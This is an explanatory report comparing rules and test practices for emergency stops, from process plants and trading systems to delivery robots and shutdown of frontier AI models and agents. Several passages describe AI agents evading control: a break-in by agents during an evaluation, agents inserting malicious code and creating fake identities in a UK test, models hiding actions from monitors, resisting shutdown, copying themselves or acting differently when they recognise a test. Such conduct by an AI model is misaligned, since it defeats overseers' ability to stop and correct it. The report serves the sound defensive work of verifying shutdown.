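The owner of the 200 robots now has a schedule based on how the stop can fail: a test every 10,000 hours or two years, another after a week idle, and one before each software release. A law or standard may still require a shorter interval or an outside tester. To compare rules from very different industries, the owner can ask whether the function must exist, whether anyone must test it, how often, and who does the testing. Rules for process plants and aircraft cover all four questions, while several newer rules for AI cover little more than the first.

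### Process plants and aircraft

Under IEC 61511, a plant calculates its own test intervals instead of following a fixed number of months. It first works out how much a safety function has to reduce the risk, which determines the highest acceptable probability of failure on demand (PFD), and then derives the test interval from the PFD calculation. Tests follow a written procedure and cover the whole chain from sensor to valve, although different parts may have different intervals. The plant also has to review the interval from time to time, and a change to the control program normally calls for a new proof test of every function it affects.

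The plant's own staff or contractors run the tests. In Britain, specialist inspectors from HSE check that the plant has followed good practice, including in the assumptions behind the calculation, such as the repair time. If the robots' owner left each discovered fault for three weeks while the robot went on working, the PFD of the stop would rise by about 0.001, even if every test were done on time.

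The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration's process safety rule requires employers to inspect and test certain equipment, including emergency shutdown systems. The frequency must follow manufacturers' recommendations and good engineering practice, and employers must test more often if operating experience shows the need. They must record the date, the tester's name, the equipment's serial number, what the tester did and the result. An auditor can check these records against the equipment.

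Aviation rules limit the probability of latent (hidden) failures. Where the FAA's 2024 rule on combined failures applies, the manufacturer must show that further protection is impractical and that a catastrophe remains unlikely once one failure is present. The probabilities of the latent failures that could combine with a given evident failure must also add up to no more than 1 in 1,000.

That last condition limits the time between checks. If a part develops one latent fault per million flight hours, the chance that it has failed reaches 1 in 1,000 after 1,000 flight hours. To stay within the same limit, the robots' stop, with 0.02 latent faults a year, would need a test every 18 days. A robot that moves at walking pace hardly needs to meet an airliner's standard, but the same calculation would apply to a driverless lorry.

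An aeroplane manufacturer proposes the necessary checks, and the regulator approves them as part of the aeroplane's airworthiness limitations. An airline must carry them out and can't lengthen the interval between them on its own authority, however good its records are. A chemical plant has more freedom because it can recalculate its own interval and defend the result to an inspector.

### Trading systems

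The EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on any or all trading venues. This covers orders already in the market. Other provisions cover stopping the program that sends new orders, which was Knight Capital's problem. They include a duty to be able to shut down the trading system without disrupting the market.

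Each firm has to assess its systems once a year and produce a validation report. The risk management function writes the report, internal audit reviews it if the firm has such a department, and senior management approves it. The yearly assessment includes a stress test of the trading systems and their controls, including the kill functionality. The firm runs the test at twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume it has handled in the past six months. Few other rules require a test under a load the system has not yet handled. Waymo's confirmation requests had not been tested this way before the San Francisco power cut.

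Software can change many times in a year, however. If a faulty change disables the kill functionality once in ten years on average, then with yearly tests it would not work about 5 per cent of the time. Firms must also test a trading system before they deploy or substantially update it. These tests should catch many of these faults if they include the kill functionality.

The US market access rule, under which the SEC fined Knight, requires brokers to review their controls at least yearly and their chief executives to certify them. Knight's review the year before its failure showed that a duty to review controls is weaker than a duty to trigger them.

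The US market-wide circuit breakers are a shared safety function. They pause trading in all US shares when the S&P 500 index falls 7 or 13 per cent in a day and end trading for the day at 20 per cent. In March 2020 they halted the market four times, for the first time since 1997. Under exchange rules that became permanent in 2022, certain member firms must join at least one industry-wide test a year. Each firm attests that it was able to receive, or tried to receive, the messages that halt and restart trading, and a firm that failed must report which messages it couldn't process. No firm could test the whole system alone, because it depends on the exchanges, the data feeds and every participant's software.

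### Vehicles and delivery robots

EU law requires cars to have a roadworthiness inspection within their first four years and every two years after that. Inspectors measure how well the brakes work, but they check airbags and electronic stability control mainly by looking at the warning lamp or reading data from the car. These checks can find only faults that the car's self-diagnosis has already detected. The list of test items now also includes eCall, a system most cars will never use, which phones the emergency services after a serious crash.

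In April 2025 the European Commission proposed new tests of electronic safety and driver-assistance systems, and yearly inspections for cars and vans more than ten years old. The method of testing matters more here than the interval. An inspector needs a target and some free space to test automatic emergency braking properly. An inspector who only reads the fault memory would pass a system that brakes too late because its camera is slightly misaligned.

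Rules for automated driving focus on approval before sale and on what happens after changes. UN Regulation 156, which applies in the EU and several other countries, requires vehicle makers to have a process for judging whether a software update affects an approved system. The certificate for that process lasts at most three years. Outside assessors therefore check the process, while the maker decides how to test each update. US federal law relies on manufacturers' own certification and on recalls, such as the one Cruise carried out after its crash.

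Since July 2026, California's AB 1777 has required companies that run driverless cars to provide a dedicated telephone line for emergency services. When officials order cars to leave or avoid an area, the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to do so. This time limit does not set how often companies must practise the response, so an auditor would want to see that a company can respond in time when many officials call at once.

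For the delivery robots, the most important law is the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. It requires autonomous mobile machinery to have a supervisory function that lets a person stop it remotely. Some safety components that use machine learning need an outside body's assessment before sale. The manufacturer's instructions must describe the necessary maintenance, but the Regulation sets no common interval for testing the remote stop.

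After work equipment is sold, EU Directive 2009/104 requires employers to arrange periodic inspections, and tests where appropriate, if the equipment can deteriorate dangerously. It also requires a special inspection after events that could make the equipment unsafe, such as modifications, accidents and "prolonged periods of inactivity". Britain has a similar duty in its Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations, one of the laws behind HSE's guidance. Testing an idle robot before sending it out again may therefore be a legal duty as well as good engineering practice, and a schedule based only on operating hours would not meet that duty.

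### The EU's rules for AI

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of *high-risk* systems, which include those used in recruitment and credit scoring. The people overseeing these systems must be able to interrupt them with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts them in a safe state. Article 15 requires the systems to be robust throughout their life and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this.

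Providers must test a high-risk system before they sell it and monitor it afterwards. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, which for many systems the provider carries out itself. None of these provisions sets an interval for testing the stop button. Monitoring will not check the button regularly unless somebody designs it to, because a year of ordinary use may not involve a single stop.

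These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the amendments known as the digital omnibus move the date to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Until the relevant date, an auditor can use Article 14 as a guide to good practice but cannot report a missing stop button as a breach of it.

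General-purpose models fall under separate rules, and developers may sign the EU's code of practice to show that they comply. Under its chapter on the most capable models, signatories assess a model fully before release and run lighter evaluations at trigger points they choose in advance, such as an amount of training computation or a wider group of users. They send the EU's AI Office an updated report on these models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and review their whole safety framework every year. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had already published similar voluntary policies. The code's deadlines and triggers apply mainly to the model's risks and the safeguards against them, so a developer could meet every deadline without rehearsing a shutdown.

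### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026, US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill on AI shutdown. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, from Lieu's office, quotes a supporter who argues that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. It would cover companies that offer such a system to others and that, together with their affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would have to require these companies to maintain the ability to stop the model from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The bill treats selective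 stops as abilities separate from a full shutdown, and Anthropic's experience with Fable 5 suggests this is sensible.

The department could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. These incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, a system hiding its actions from a monitor, a loss of control, and unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. The company would have to carry out the order, preserve the model and its records, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify compliance through an audit, inspection or other review.

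This audit comes after the switch has been needed. The text requires companies to maintain the capability but not to test it at any set interval. The word "annually" applies to the department, which would have to update its rules each year. Suppose faults disable a company's shutdown once in ten years on average. If nobody tests it, the chance that it has stopped working after three years is 26 per cent. With quarterly tests that find every fault, the chance that it isn't working would average about 1 per cent.

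Another clause weakens the incentive to test. A violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, this would protect even a company that discovered the defect while trying to obey a shutdown order. Without the exemption, penalties for violating the provisions on emergency orders could reach $20 million a day. The exemption would be easier to defend if it applied only to companies that had tested the switch recently.

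The definition of an incident excludes anything that happens in red-teaming or other structured testing. This makes sense for drills, because companies would test less if every failure counted against them, but it also means the department would not hear about a shutdown that failed in a drill. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that lawmakers supported the bill by citing a break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. That break-in happened during an evaluation, so a company could argue that a similar one would not be a covered incident.

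The department could close some of these gaps without a change to the bill. It would write the detailed rules, publish voluntary standards for shutdown within 180 days, and have the power to investigate and demand documents. Congress could also add a short requirement for a test at least every quarter and after each significant change, with the results available to the department.

### California's proposals

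California considered a similar duty earlier. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of certain models to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly. It would also have required outside audits, as CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) recounts, and the bill's text made them yearly from 2026. SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. CalMatters describes the reporting threshold as high, since an incident must involve death, injury or an actual catastrophe. A shutdown that failed without causing such harm would therefore not have to be reported.

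After the break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026, Newsom returned to the idea. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, gave state agencies until 16 November to advise on several changes to the law. One was a "kill switch" for frontier models, with an independent organisation verifying "on an ongoing basis" that it works. The order itself did not require any company to install a kill switch, as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) reports.

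The agencies' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, links having a shutdown switch to proving that it works. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), companies would need verified protocols for containing risks and shutting models down, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* adds that companies would prepare these protocols with their cloud providers. The protocols would cover halting training, disabling autonomous agents and cutting off access, and independent technical bodies would test them periodically.

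The proposed tests would check more than whether a shutdown works under normal conditions. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, describes a duty to look for ways a shutdown could fail. The model might resist, it might already have copied itself to another computer, or outsiders might have gained access to the shutdown controls.

Under the federal bill, the department could give an order once an incident had occurred, whereas California's proposal would let the state do so when a catastrophe was imminent and the company was failing to respond. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the state would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order when the danger has passed. The state's emergency services office would investigate after each order and update its guidance. Companies would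 also have to report most critical incidents within two days instead of 15, and any loss of control would count, even if it hurt no one.

Whoever drafts the law will still have to choose a specific interval, because "ongoing" and "periodic" don't set one. A yearly test would match the EU's trading rule but would be too infrequent for a model that changes every few weeks. A better rule might copy IEC 61511 by setting how reliable the shutdown must be and letting each company calculate its own test interval, subject to a maximum and a requirement to test after changes. But the calculation needs failure rates, and nobody has enough records of model shutdowns to estimate them well. A fixed quarterly maximum would be cruder but easier to enforce.

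The verifiers will also take time to appear. The September order gives the state until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria by which organisations can apply. The recommendations have no legal force, and the legislature does not return until 7 December 2026. Wiblin notes that an ordinary law passed in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028. A two-thirds majority in both houses could make it effective on signature. A law from a special session would need only a simple majority, but would take effect about three months after the session ended.

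### Objections to mandated switches

Many businesses now depend on a few models, and TechRepublic raises the concern that a sudden shutdown under the federal bill could interrupt their work. The bill partly addresses this by requiring the department to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, as well as slower or narrower measures, including a move to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. Those fallbacks are also rarely used safety functions. If a hospital's backup system has never taken over the full load, the official deciding on a shutdown doesn't know how much it will disrupt the hospital.

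A switch also works only on systems its owner controls. Al Bayan reports that the Californian authors acknowledge that it is hard to disable models already running on independent servers. A test of the developer's own data centres would not reveal this limit, so the verifier should record which copies the switch cannot disable.

Others worry about who would hold the power. Wiblin expects companies to challenge California's plan on the grounds that it violates free speech and due process and regulates beyond the state's borders. Under that plan, an order would stay in force while a court reviewed it, although the developer could seek a temporary injunction. Under the federal bill, the department has five days to answer a company's petition, and if it doesn't answer, the petition is denied. The order stays in force throughout, so a mistaken one could keep a model offline for most of a week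 before the company reached a court. The withdrawal of Fable 5 showed that a legal order can stop much more than its target.

Attackers might want the shutdown switch too, because whoever controls it can take a widely used service offline. Requiring two people to approve a shutdown makes misuse harder but makes the shutdown more likely to fail, since either person may have left or be unreachable. Naming deputies reduces that risk.

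Outside testing depends on having enough independent testers. Rif Saurous of the evaluation organisation METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The report recommends that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies. Wiblin thinks there are not yet enough qualified evaluators to audit every laboratory in depth. This may be the most practical obstacle, since requiring frequent outside tests without enough testers would probably lead to superficial audits.

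Most of these objections concern who may use a shutdown switch and when, and they give little reason to leave an existing one untested. A company that opposes government shutdown orders still needs to stop its own model if something goes wrong. A full test does risk disruption, which helps explain why lawmakers find it easier to require a capability than proof that it works.

The table compares the main rules and proposals as they stood in early December 2026.

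| Rule | Must the function exist? | Must anyone test it? | How often? | By whom? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61511, process plants | Yes, where the risk analysis calls for it | Yes | At the interval from the PFD calculation, and after program changes | The plant, with inspectors checking |
| FAA rule of 2024 | Yes, where safety depends on it | Yes, where the safety assessment relies on a check | At the interval in the airworthiness limitations | The airline, at intervals the regulator approves |
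| EU Regulation 2017/589, trading | Yes | Yes | Yearly, with tests before substantial updates | The firm |
| US market-wide circuit breakers | Yes | Yes | At least one industry test a year | Exchanges and designated firms |
| EU car inspection | Depends on the car's type approval | Yes for listed items, often by warning lamp | After four years, then every two | Authorised inspectors |
| EU Machinery Regulation, from January 2027 | Yes, a remote stop for autonomous mobile machinery | Before sale, then under the maker's instructions | No common interval | The maker, and an outside body for some learned components |
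| EU work equipment directive | Depends on the equipment | Yes, where it can deteriorate dangerously | Periodically, and after changes, accidents or long inactivity | Competent persons chosen by the employer |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 15, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, for high-risk systems | Before sale, with monitoring afterwards | No interval; new assessment after a substantial modification | The provider, and an outside body for some systems |
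| EU code of practice, general-purpose models | No specific shutdown duty | Yes, for model risks and safeguards | Before release and at trigger points; reports at least every six months | The developer, often with outside evaluators |
| AI Kill Switch Act, a bill | Yes | No; an audit follows a shutdown order | No interval | The Department of Homeland Security, after an order |
| California's November report, recommendations | Yes | Yes | Periodically, with no fixed number of months | Licensed independent organisations |

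## Designing and running the test

Even where the law requires a test of the robots' remote stop, it leaves most of the test's design to the owner. A yearly test could mean watching a light turn green on the console or stopping a fully loaded robot on a wet hill. The owner has to decide what starts the test, how much of the chain from camera to brake it covers, whether it happens during live operation, what counts as a pass, and how the robot returns to service.

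### What starts the test

How to run a test depends on why it is due. A test before a software release checks whether the new code handles the stop command, and the technician can repeat it as often as necessary. After an idle week, the likely fault is a seized brake, which perhaps only the first stop will reveal. A practice press of the button may free the brake and let the recorded test pass, so the record should show the first attempt.

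The owner also chooses where in the chain the test begins. A test that begins when a technician presses the button skips the camera, the screen and the operator's decision. Green and Bell want testers to manipulate the input devices to simulate abnormal conditions, and to check what happens when the signal or a supply such as power is lost. For the robot, a technician could push a dummy into its path and wait for the control room operator to react.

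Green and Bell also recommend that a senior, competent person try out a new procedure on the real equipment before anyone relies on it. The trial might show that technicians can't do the wet-slope test because the depot has no slope. Without the trial, they might skip that step for years and still sign the form.

### Partial and full tests

Process plants have long had to choose between a thorough test and a convenient one. A shutdown valve in a pipeline normally stands open. Closing it fully often means shutting down the plant, which is expensive, and both the shutdown and the restart carry risks. Many plants therefore use *partial stroke testing*, which moves the valve perhaps 15 or 20 per cent of the way towards closed and then returns it. This shows that the valve isn't stuck without disturbing the process.

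*Imperfect Proof-Testing*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, describes two ways a plant can use partial tests. It can add them to its existing full tests, which lowers the probability of failure on demand (PFD), or it can use them to justify less frequent full tests, which saves money and leaves the PFD unchanged. An auditor who sees a new programme of partial tests should ask whether full tests have become less frequent.

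According to figures in Process Industry Informer, a partial test of a valve reveals 60 per cent of its latent faults. Adding a full closure raises this to 70 per cent, and doing that closure under operating conditions raises it to 90 per cent. Realistic conditions therefore add twenty percentage points, twice as much as testing the rest of the valve's travel. None of the three tests reveals the remaining 10 per cent.

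Engineers have separate names for the two kinds of gap. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Testing and Maintenance*, call a test *partial* when somebody has deliberately limited its scope, and *imperfect* when it falls short because of the conditions or how people carry it out. The distinction matters to an auditor because the owner usually knows what a partial test leaves out, but may believe that an imperfect test, such as a stop on a level depot floor, is complete.

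The remote stop has its own partial test, in which the console sends a command that the robot acknowledges without stopping. This takes a second and disturbs nobody. A full test stops the robot with its emergency brake. To compare the two tests' coverage, the owner can use Rausand and Lundteigen's method for valves. For each test, the owner estimates what share of latent faults each type makes up, multiplies it by the chance that the test reveals that type, and adds the results. The figures below are assumptions, chosen to match the coverage of 70 and 95 per cent used earlier.

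| Type of fault | Share of latent faults | Revealed by acknowledgement | Revealed by a depot stop | Revealed by a loaded stop on a wet slope with a weak signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio link and command | 30% | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Brake and release circuit | 50% | 0 | 80% | 96% |
| Stop routine in the controller | 20% | 0 | 30% | 85% |
| Test coverage | | 24% | 70% | 95% |

The acknowledgement test is still worth running every night because it costs almost nothing, but it can't replace a stop.

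Rausand and Lundteigen add a second factor, the chance that the recorded result is right. If testers overlook one in ten of the faults that the depot stop exposes, its coverage falls from 70 to 63 per cent. Coverage also depends on how the test triggers the mechanism. If a technician triggers the brake from a laptop plugged into the robot because that is quicker than calling the control room, the test leaves out the console and the mobile network.

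Stopping one robot also doesn't show that the owner can stop the fleet. If the console sends ten commands a second, the last of 200 robots gets its command after 20 seconds, having travelled 28 metres at walking pace. Restarting the fleet could take two operators 50 minutes if they have to look at each robot and confirm that it may move, at 30 seconds a robot. The owner could measure both delays at closing time, with few robots on the street, by stopping and restarting 20 robots, then 100, then all 200.

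### What counts as a pass

The owner should write down the pass mark before the test, as a number where possible. Suppose the robot must stop within two metres of where it was when the operator pressed the button. It moves at 1.4 metres a second, so if the command takes half a second to arrive, the robot rolls 0.7 metres before the brake acts. It then travels a further v²/2a while braking, where v is the speed and a the deceleration.

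| Conditions | Command delay | Deceleration | Rolled before braking | Braking distance | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, level floor | 0.5 s | 1.0 m/s² | 0.70 m | 0.98 m | 1.68 m | Pass |
| Wet slope | 0.5 s | 0.6 m/s² | 0.70 m | 1.63 m | 2.33 m | Fail |
| Dry, level, weak signal | 1.5 s | 1.0 m/s² | 2.10 m | 0.98 m | 3.08 m | Fail |

The tester has to start the stopwatch when the operator presses the button. Starting it when the brake clicks would pass the robot in all three cases, because the braking distance alone is always under two metres. The tester should also record the stopping distance to show how much margin is left, since a robot that stops in 1.95 metres today may not pass next year. Chemical Processing makes the same argument about valves, whose actuators can weaken while the force needed to move the valve grows.

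The measuring equipment can also be wrong. Green and Bell want every instrument calibrated regularly. If one is found to be faulty, they want the owner to recheck the equipment tested with it since its last good calibration. If the depot's timer ran slow for six months, the owner could have to repeat a hundred tests.

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), an assessment catalogue from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, details what a tester should trigger and check in an AI system. For each response that puts the system into a fail-safe state, the developer specifies which errors should trigger it, how long it may take to begin, what the safe state is, where relevant how reliably the system must reach that state, and how much damage is acceptable on the way. The tester then deliberately triggers the detection mechanisms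 in the model and in the surrounding software and hardware, and documents whether the system reaches the safe state.

Some errors call for two responses in turn. If the robot's camera freezes, the robot might carry on for a second using the last good picture, then stop if no new picture arrives. The catalogue requires tests to trigger the second response where one exists. Covering the lens for half a second would trigger only the first.

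The test should also continue after the robot stops. For applications with a high need for protection, the catalogue requires a stop function that takes priority over every other function and stays active until somebody explicitly confirms a reset. The tester can check this by sending the halted robot a new delivery order, which it should ignore.

Poretschkin and colleagues also want all these safety functions, and the links between them, tested in the real world before a system goes into operation. Functions that work separately can interfere with each other. Suppose the robot halts automatically when it loses its signal and releases that halt when the signal returns. If the operator presses stop and the signal then drops out and comes back, the robot may cancel both halts and drive off. A tester would have to create that sequence deliberately.

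The safe state depends on the machine and where it is. The catalogue's examples are a robot vacuum cleaner, which can switch off, and a moving driverless vehicle, which may need to slow down gradually and send warnings. Even if a delivery robot's stop function works correctly, the robot is not in a safe state if it stops on a tram line.

### Confirming that an AI agent has stopped

An AI agent that replies "I have stopped" has passed only the equivalent of the robot's acknowledgement test. In August 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on agents after several incidents in which AI systems took unintended actions. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that the NCSC wants organisations to be able to halt an agent immediately. The NCSC warns that stopping the AI process may not be enough, and that organisations may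 also have to restrict the agent's network access quickly and cut its connection to the servers that run its model. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the centre also advises against relying only on safeguards built into the model or the agent framework, because these can be bypassed.

An agent's work can continue after its process ends, because the program may restart, instructions already sent may still take effect, or the agent may have handed part of the job to a second agent. Gulf News gives the example of a payment instruction, where somebody has to find out whether the payment is pending, is complete or can still be stopped.

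A test therefore has to confirm several separate things, each from a record that the agent doesn't control.

| What the test confirms | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|
| The process has ended and does not restart | The server's list of running programs |
| The agent can't reach the network | Firewall or proxy logs that show blocked attempts |
| The model no longer answers the agent | Request logs on the model's servers |
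| The agent's passwords and access keys no longer work | A tester's attempt to use them |
| Other agents working for it have stopped | Each agent's own server and network logs |
| Somebody has traced the instructions already sent | The payment, email or booking system |

The tester has to watch these records for longer than the longest retry delay in any part of the system. If a scheduler restarts failed jobs every hour, ten minutes without activity is weak evidence that the agent has stopped for good. It helps to give the agent a harmless task such as adding a line to an external file every ten seconds. The time between the stop order and the last line shows how long the agent kept working.

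*How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, describes how a simpler test could mislead. In its hypothetical case, an officer suspends an AI system's authority to redirect military shipments. The main interface acknowledges the order, but a delegated agent keeps issuing changes through a separate service until it is too late to cancel them safely. The article proposes confirming every stop with independent records.

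Agents that work together should be tested together. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* calls this a stand-down drill, in which the organisation tells the agents to stop, then checks that they have lost access to its systems and are no longer doing anything. A team is harder to stop than one agent. If each agent's stop function works 99 per cent of the time and failures are independent, the chance that all of a hundred agents stop is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. Any agent still running might also be able to restart the others.

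Some AI models recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently, so passing a recognisable test is weak evidence of what the model would do in a real emergency. Suppose an agent obeys 299 stop orders in a row, which would normally support a failure probability below 1 per cent. If it recognised 240 of them as tests, only the other 59 are good evidence, and they support a failure probability below about 5 per cent. The problem is smaller for a stop that doesn't need the model's cooperation. A revoked access key is useless to the agent whether or not it knows about the test, although an agent that expected a real shutdown might have prepared another means of access.

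### Test demands in live operation

The operator usually knows when a depot test is under way. The alternative is to place test demands in live operation, at a rate the owner knows and the operator can't predict.

Airports test their baggage screeners with *threat image projection*. Software adds an image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. A screener who reports the threat learns immediately that it was fictional, and one who lets the bag through gets a message saying they missed it. This measures how often screeners detect threats, but it doesn't test the later response, such as whether the police would arrive.

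The robots' owner could add a picture of a child in the road to a camera feed and see whether the operator presses the button. If the robot then actually stops, the test covers almost the whole chain. Adding 280 simulated demands a year to the 20 real ones would bring the fleet to 300 in one year instead of 15 years. The simulated demands count towards the 299 needed to claim a failure rate below 1 per cent only if they are as varied and difficult as real ones and the software stays the same. A smaller number would still help measure how often operators miss a hazard. If they miss six of 100 simulated hazards, their true miss rate is probably between 2 and 13 per cent.

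Knowing the rate lets the owner check the test. If the software should have added 280 pictures and the log contains 250 responses, the other 30 were either missed or never appeared on a screen, and someone should find out which.

The main danger is that operators will confuse tests with real emergencies. With 280 test demands and 20 real ones, 14 out of 15 demands are tests, and operators may begin to assume that the next one is too. They should therefore not learn that a demand was a test until they have responded in full.

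The opposite mistake, treating a test as real, has also happened. On 9 November 1979, a recorded missile-attack scenario was mistakenly sent outside the headquarters of North American Aerospace Defense Command, and air-defence aircraft took off in response. According to Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order*, built-in checks exposed the false warning in less than six minutes. A test demand needs a label that stays attached to it in every system it reaches, even if the operator can't see the label until afterwards. Otherwise, a simulated child in the road could be recorded as real in an accident report or in the data used to train the next version of the navigation software.

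### Making the backup path routine

Software engineers sometimes avoid the need for special tests by using the emergency path routinely. In *Crash-Only Software*, Candea and Fox (2003) proposed programs with no normal shutdown procedure, which stop only by crashing and start only by running their recovery code. Because that code runs at every start, a fault in it shows up quickly.

Netflix applied a similar idea to its servers. Its Chaos Monkey program, which Basiri and colleagues (2016) describe in *Chaos Engineering*, shuts off randomly chosen servers in the live service. Engineers know this will happen, so they have to build services that survive it. Netflix ran the program during working hours, when staff could deal with any trouble.

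A backup that stays idle can fail when it is needed, as Gabrielson, an Amazon engineer, shows in *Avoiding Fallback in Distributed Systems*. Around 2001, Amazon's web servers looked up delivery speeds in a local data store and queried the main database if that store failed. When the stores failed on all the servers at about the same time, their requests overwhelmed the database, taking down the website and the warehouses that also depended on it. The backup would have worked for one server, but it had never handled requests from all of them at once.

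The control room could park the robots at the end of each working day by sending them all the remote stop command, which closes their emergency brakes. A seized brake or a changed command format would then show up that evening instead of at the next scheduled test. Each robot would need to push gently against its closed brake with its motors, because a stationary robot looks the same whether or not its brake has closed. The parts still rarely exercised would be the operator's decision to stop a robot and the brake's behaviour at speed, in the wet or under load.

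Similarly, an AI company could end every completed agent job by running its emergency procedure, which revokes the agent's keys and cuts its network access. The procedure might then run thousands of times a day, but only on agents that had finished their work, so the company would still have to test it on busy ones. The company could test a backup model by sending it 1 per cent of ordinary traffic every day and all ordinary traffic for an hour each month. The monthly test is needed because Amazon's failure would not have appeared at 1 per cent.

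Routine use can wear out a safety function. A brake that closes every evening makes 3,650 extra stops in ten years, so the owner needs to know that its lining will last. Routine use is also harder for functions with side effects, such as discharging a fire extinguisher.

### Harm done by tests

A test can cause the outage the owner wanted to prevent. A partial stroke test may move a valve too far and shut down the plant, and because of this risk many operators install the equipment for such tests but don't use it. Process Industry Informer notes that even a partial test leaves a plant without its shutdown valve for a while. For the same reason, a robot tested on a public street needs a technician beside it with a separate means of stopping it if a real danger arises.

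The reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986 during a safety test. The staff wanted to know whether a slowing turbine could power cooling pumps until the diesel generators took over. The plan called for a reactor power of at least 700 megawatts, but power had dropped far below that, and the crew went ahead at about 200, where this type of reactor was unstable. A test plan should specify the conditions under which the test must stop and require someone present to have the authority to stop it.

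Tests of AI can also affect people who never agreed to take part. According to the first of the two Eurasia Review articles, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs during a 2026 cyber evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to win approval. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the model providers' cyber classifiers, its normal practice for measuring models' full ability. The institute found no resulting harm. A tester who has to disable one protection should replace it with another, such as a copy of the outside website that the agent can attack safely.

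The NCSC suggests that organisations may want to run early experiments with agents during office hours, when more people can watch, before letting them run overnight. A stop test should also start small, with one robot on a quiet street, then several, then a busy evening. It should eventually include a night or a weekend, to check that the procedure still works when the senior engineer is not at her desk.

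After a test, someone has to return the system to normal. During the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, two valves that should have let emergency water reach the steam generators were closed, and operators took eight minutes to notice. The presidential commission found that staff had tested the system two days before, which involved closing the valves, but it couldn't establish why they were still closed. Operations Engineer's *Testing of safety systems* warns about the overrides and jamming devices that make tests possible, and recommends that the procedure include a check by a second person.

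For the robot, the technician removes the test settings, confirms that the console shows the robot as in service, and then stops it once more with the ordinary command. Restarting an agent takes longer because its unfinished work may be in a bad state. Gulf News advises checking incomplete transactions, correcting records and looking for scheduled work that is still active before restarting. It also recommends that organisations agree in advance on who may approve the restart.

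A second person's check helps, but people who rarely find mistakes tend to look less carefully. If technicians leave one robot in 200 in test mode, the second person has nothing to find in 199 checks out of 200. If they catch 90 per cent of the mistakes, one robot in 2,000 goes out without a working stop. If they catch only 70 per cent, one in 667 does. An automatic message that lists every robot still in test mode doesn't have this weakness.

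### People who rarely see an emergency

The figure of 30 per cent comes from a visual-search experiment. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of baggage. They kept the pictures equally difficult and changed only the share that contained a tool.

| Share of pictures with a target | Targets missed |
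|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

When targets were rare, the volunteers learned that "nothing there" was nearly always the right answer, so they gave up sooner, often in less time than they took on average to find a tool.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007) disputed this explanation in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. When they let volunteers correct their previous answer, most of the extra misses disappeared, which suggests that people had often seen the target but pressed the wrong key out of habit. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) then found that in harder searches people still missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves. The remote stop console should make corrections easy, because an operator who dismisses a picture too quickly may have a second or two to change their mind, but this won't help an operator who never saw the child.

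Training alone doesn't seem to remove the effect. Wolfe and other colleagues found it again in 2013 among newly trained airport screeners. This is a further argument for false threat images, which make targets less rare as well as measuring performance. The rate has to be fairly high, though. Suppose an operator looks at 1,000 requests for help a week, of which one shows real danger. Adding nine false dangers raises the share to 1 per cent, where the volunteers still missed 30 per cent. Reaching 10 per cent takes about 100, and at ten seconds each they would occupy the operator for some 17 minutes a week. (The percentages come from a laboratory and may not carry over exactly to a control room.)

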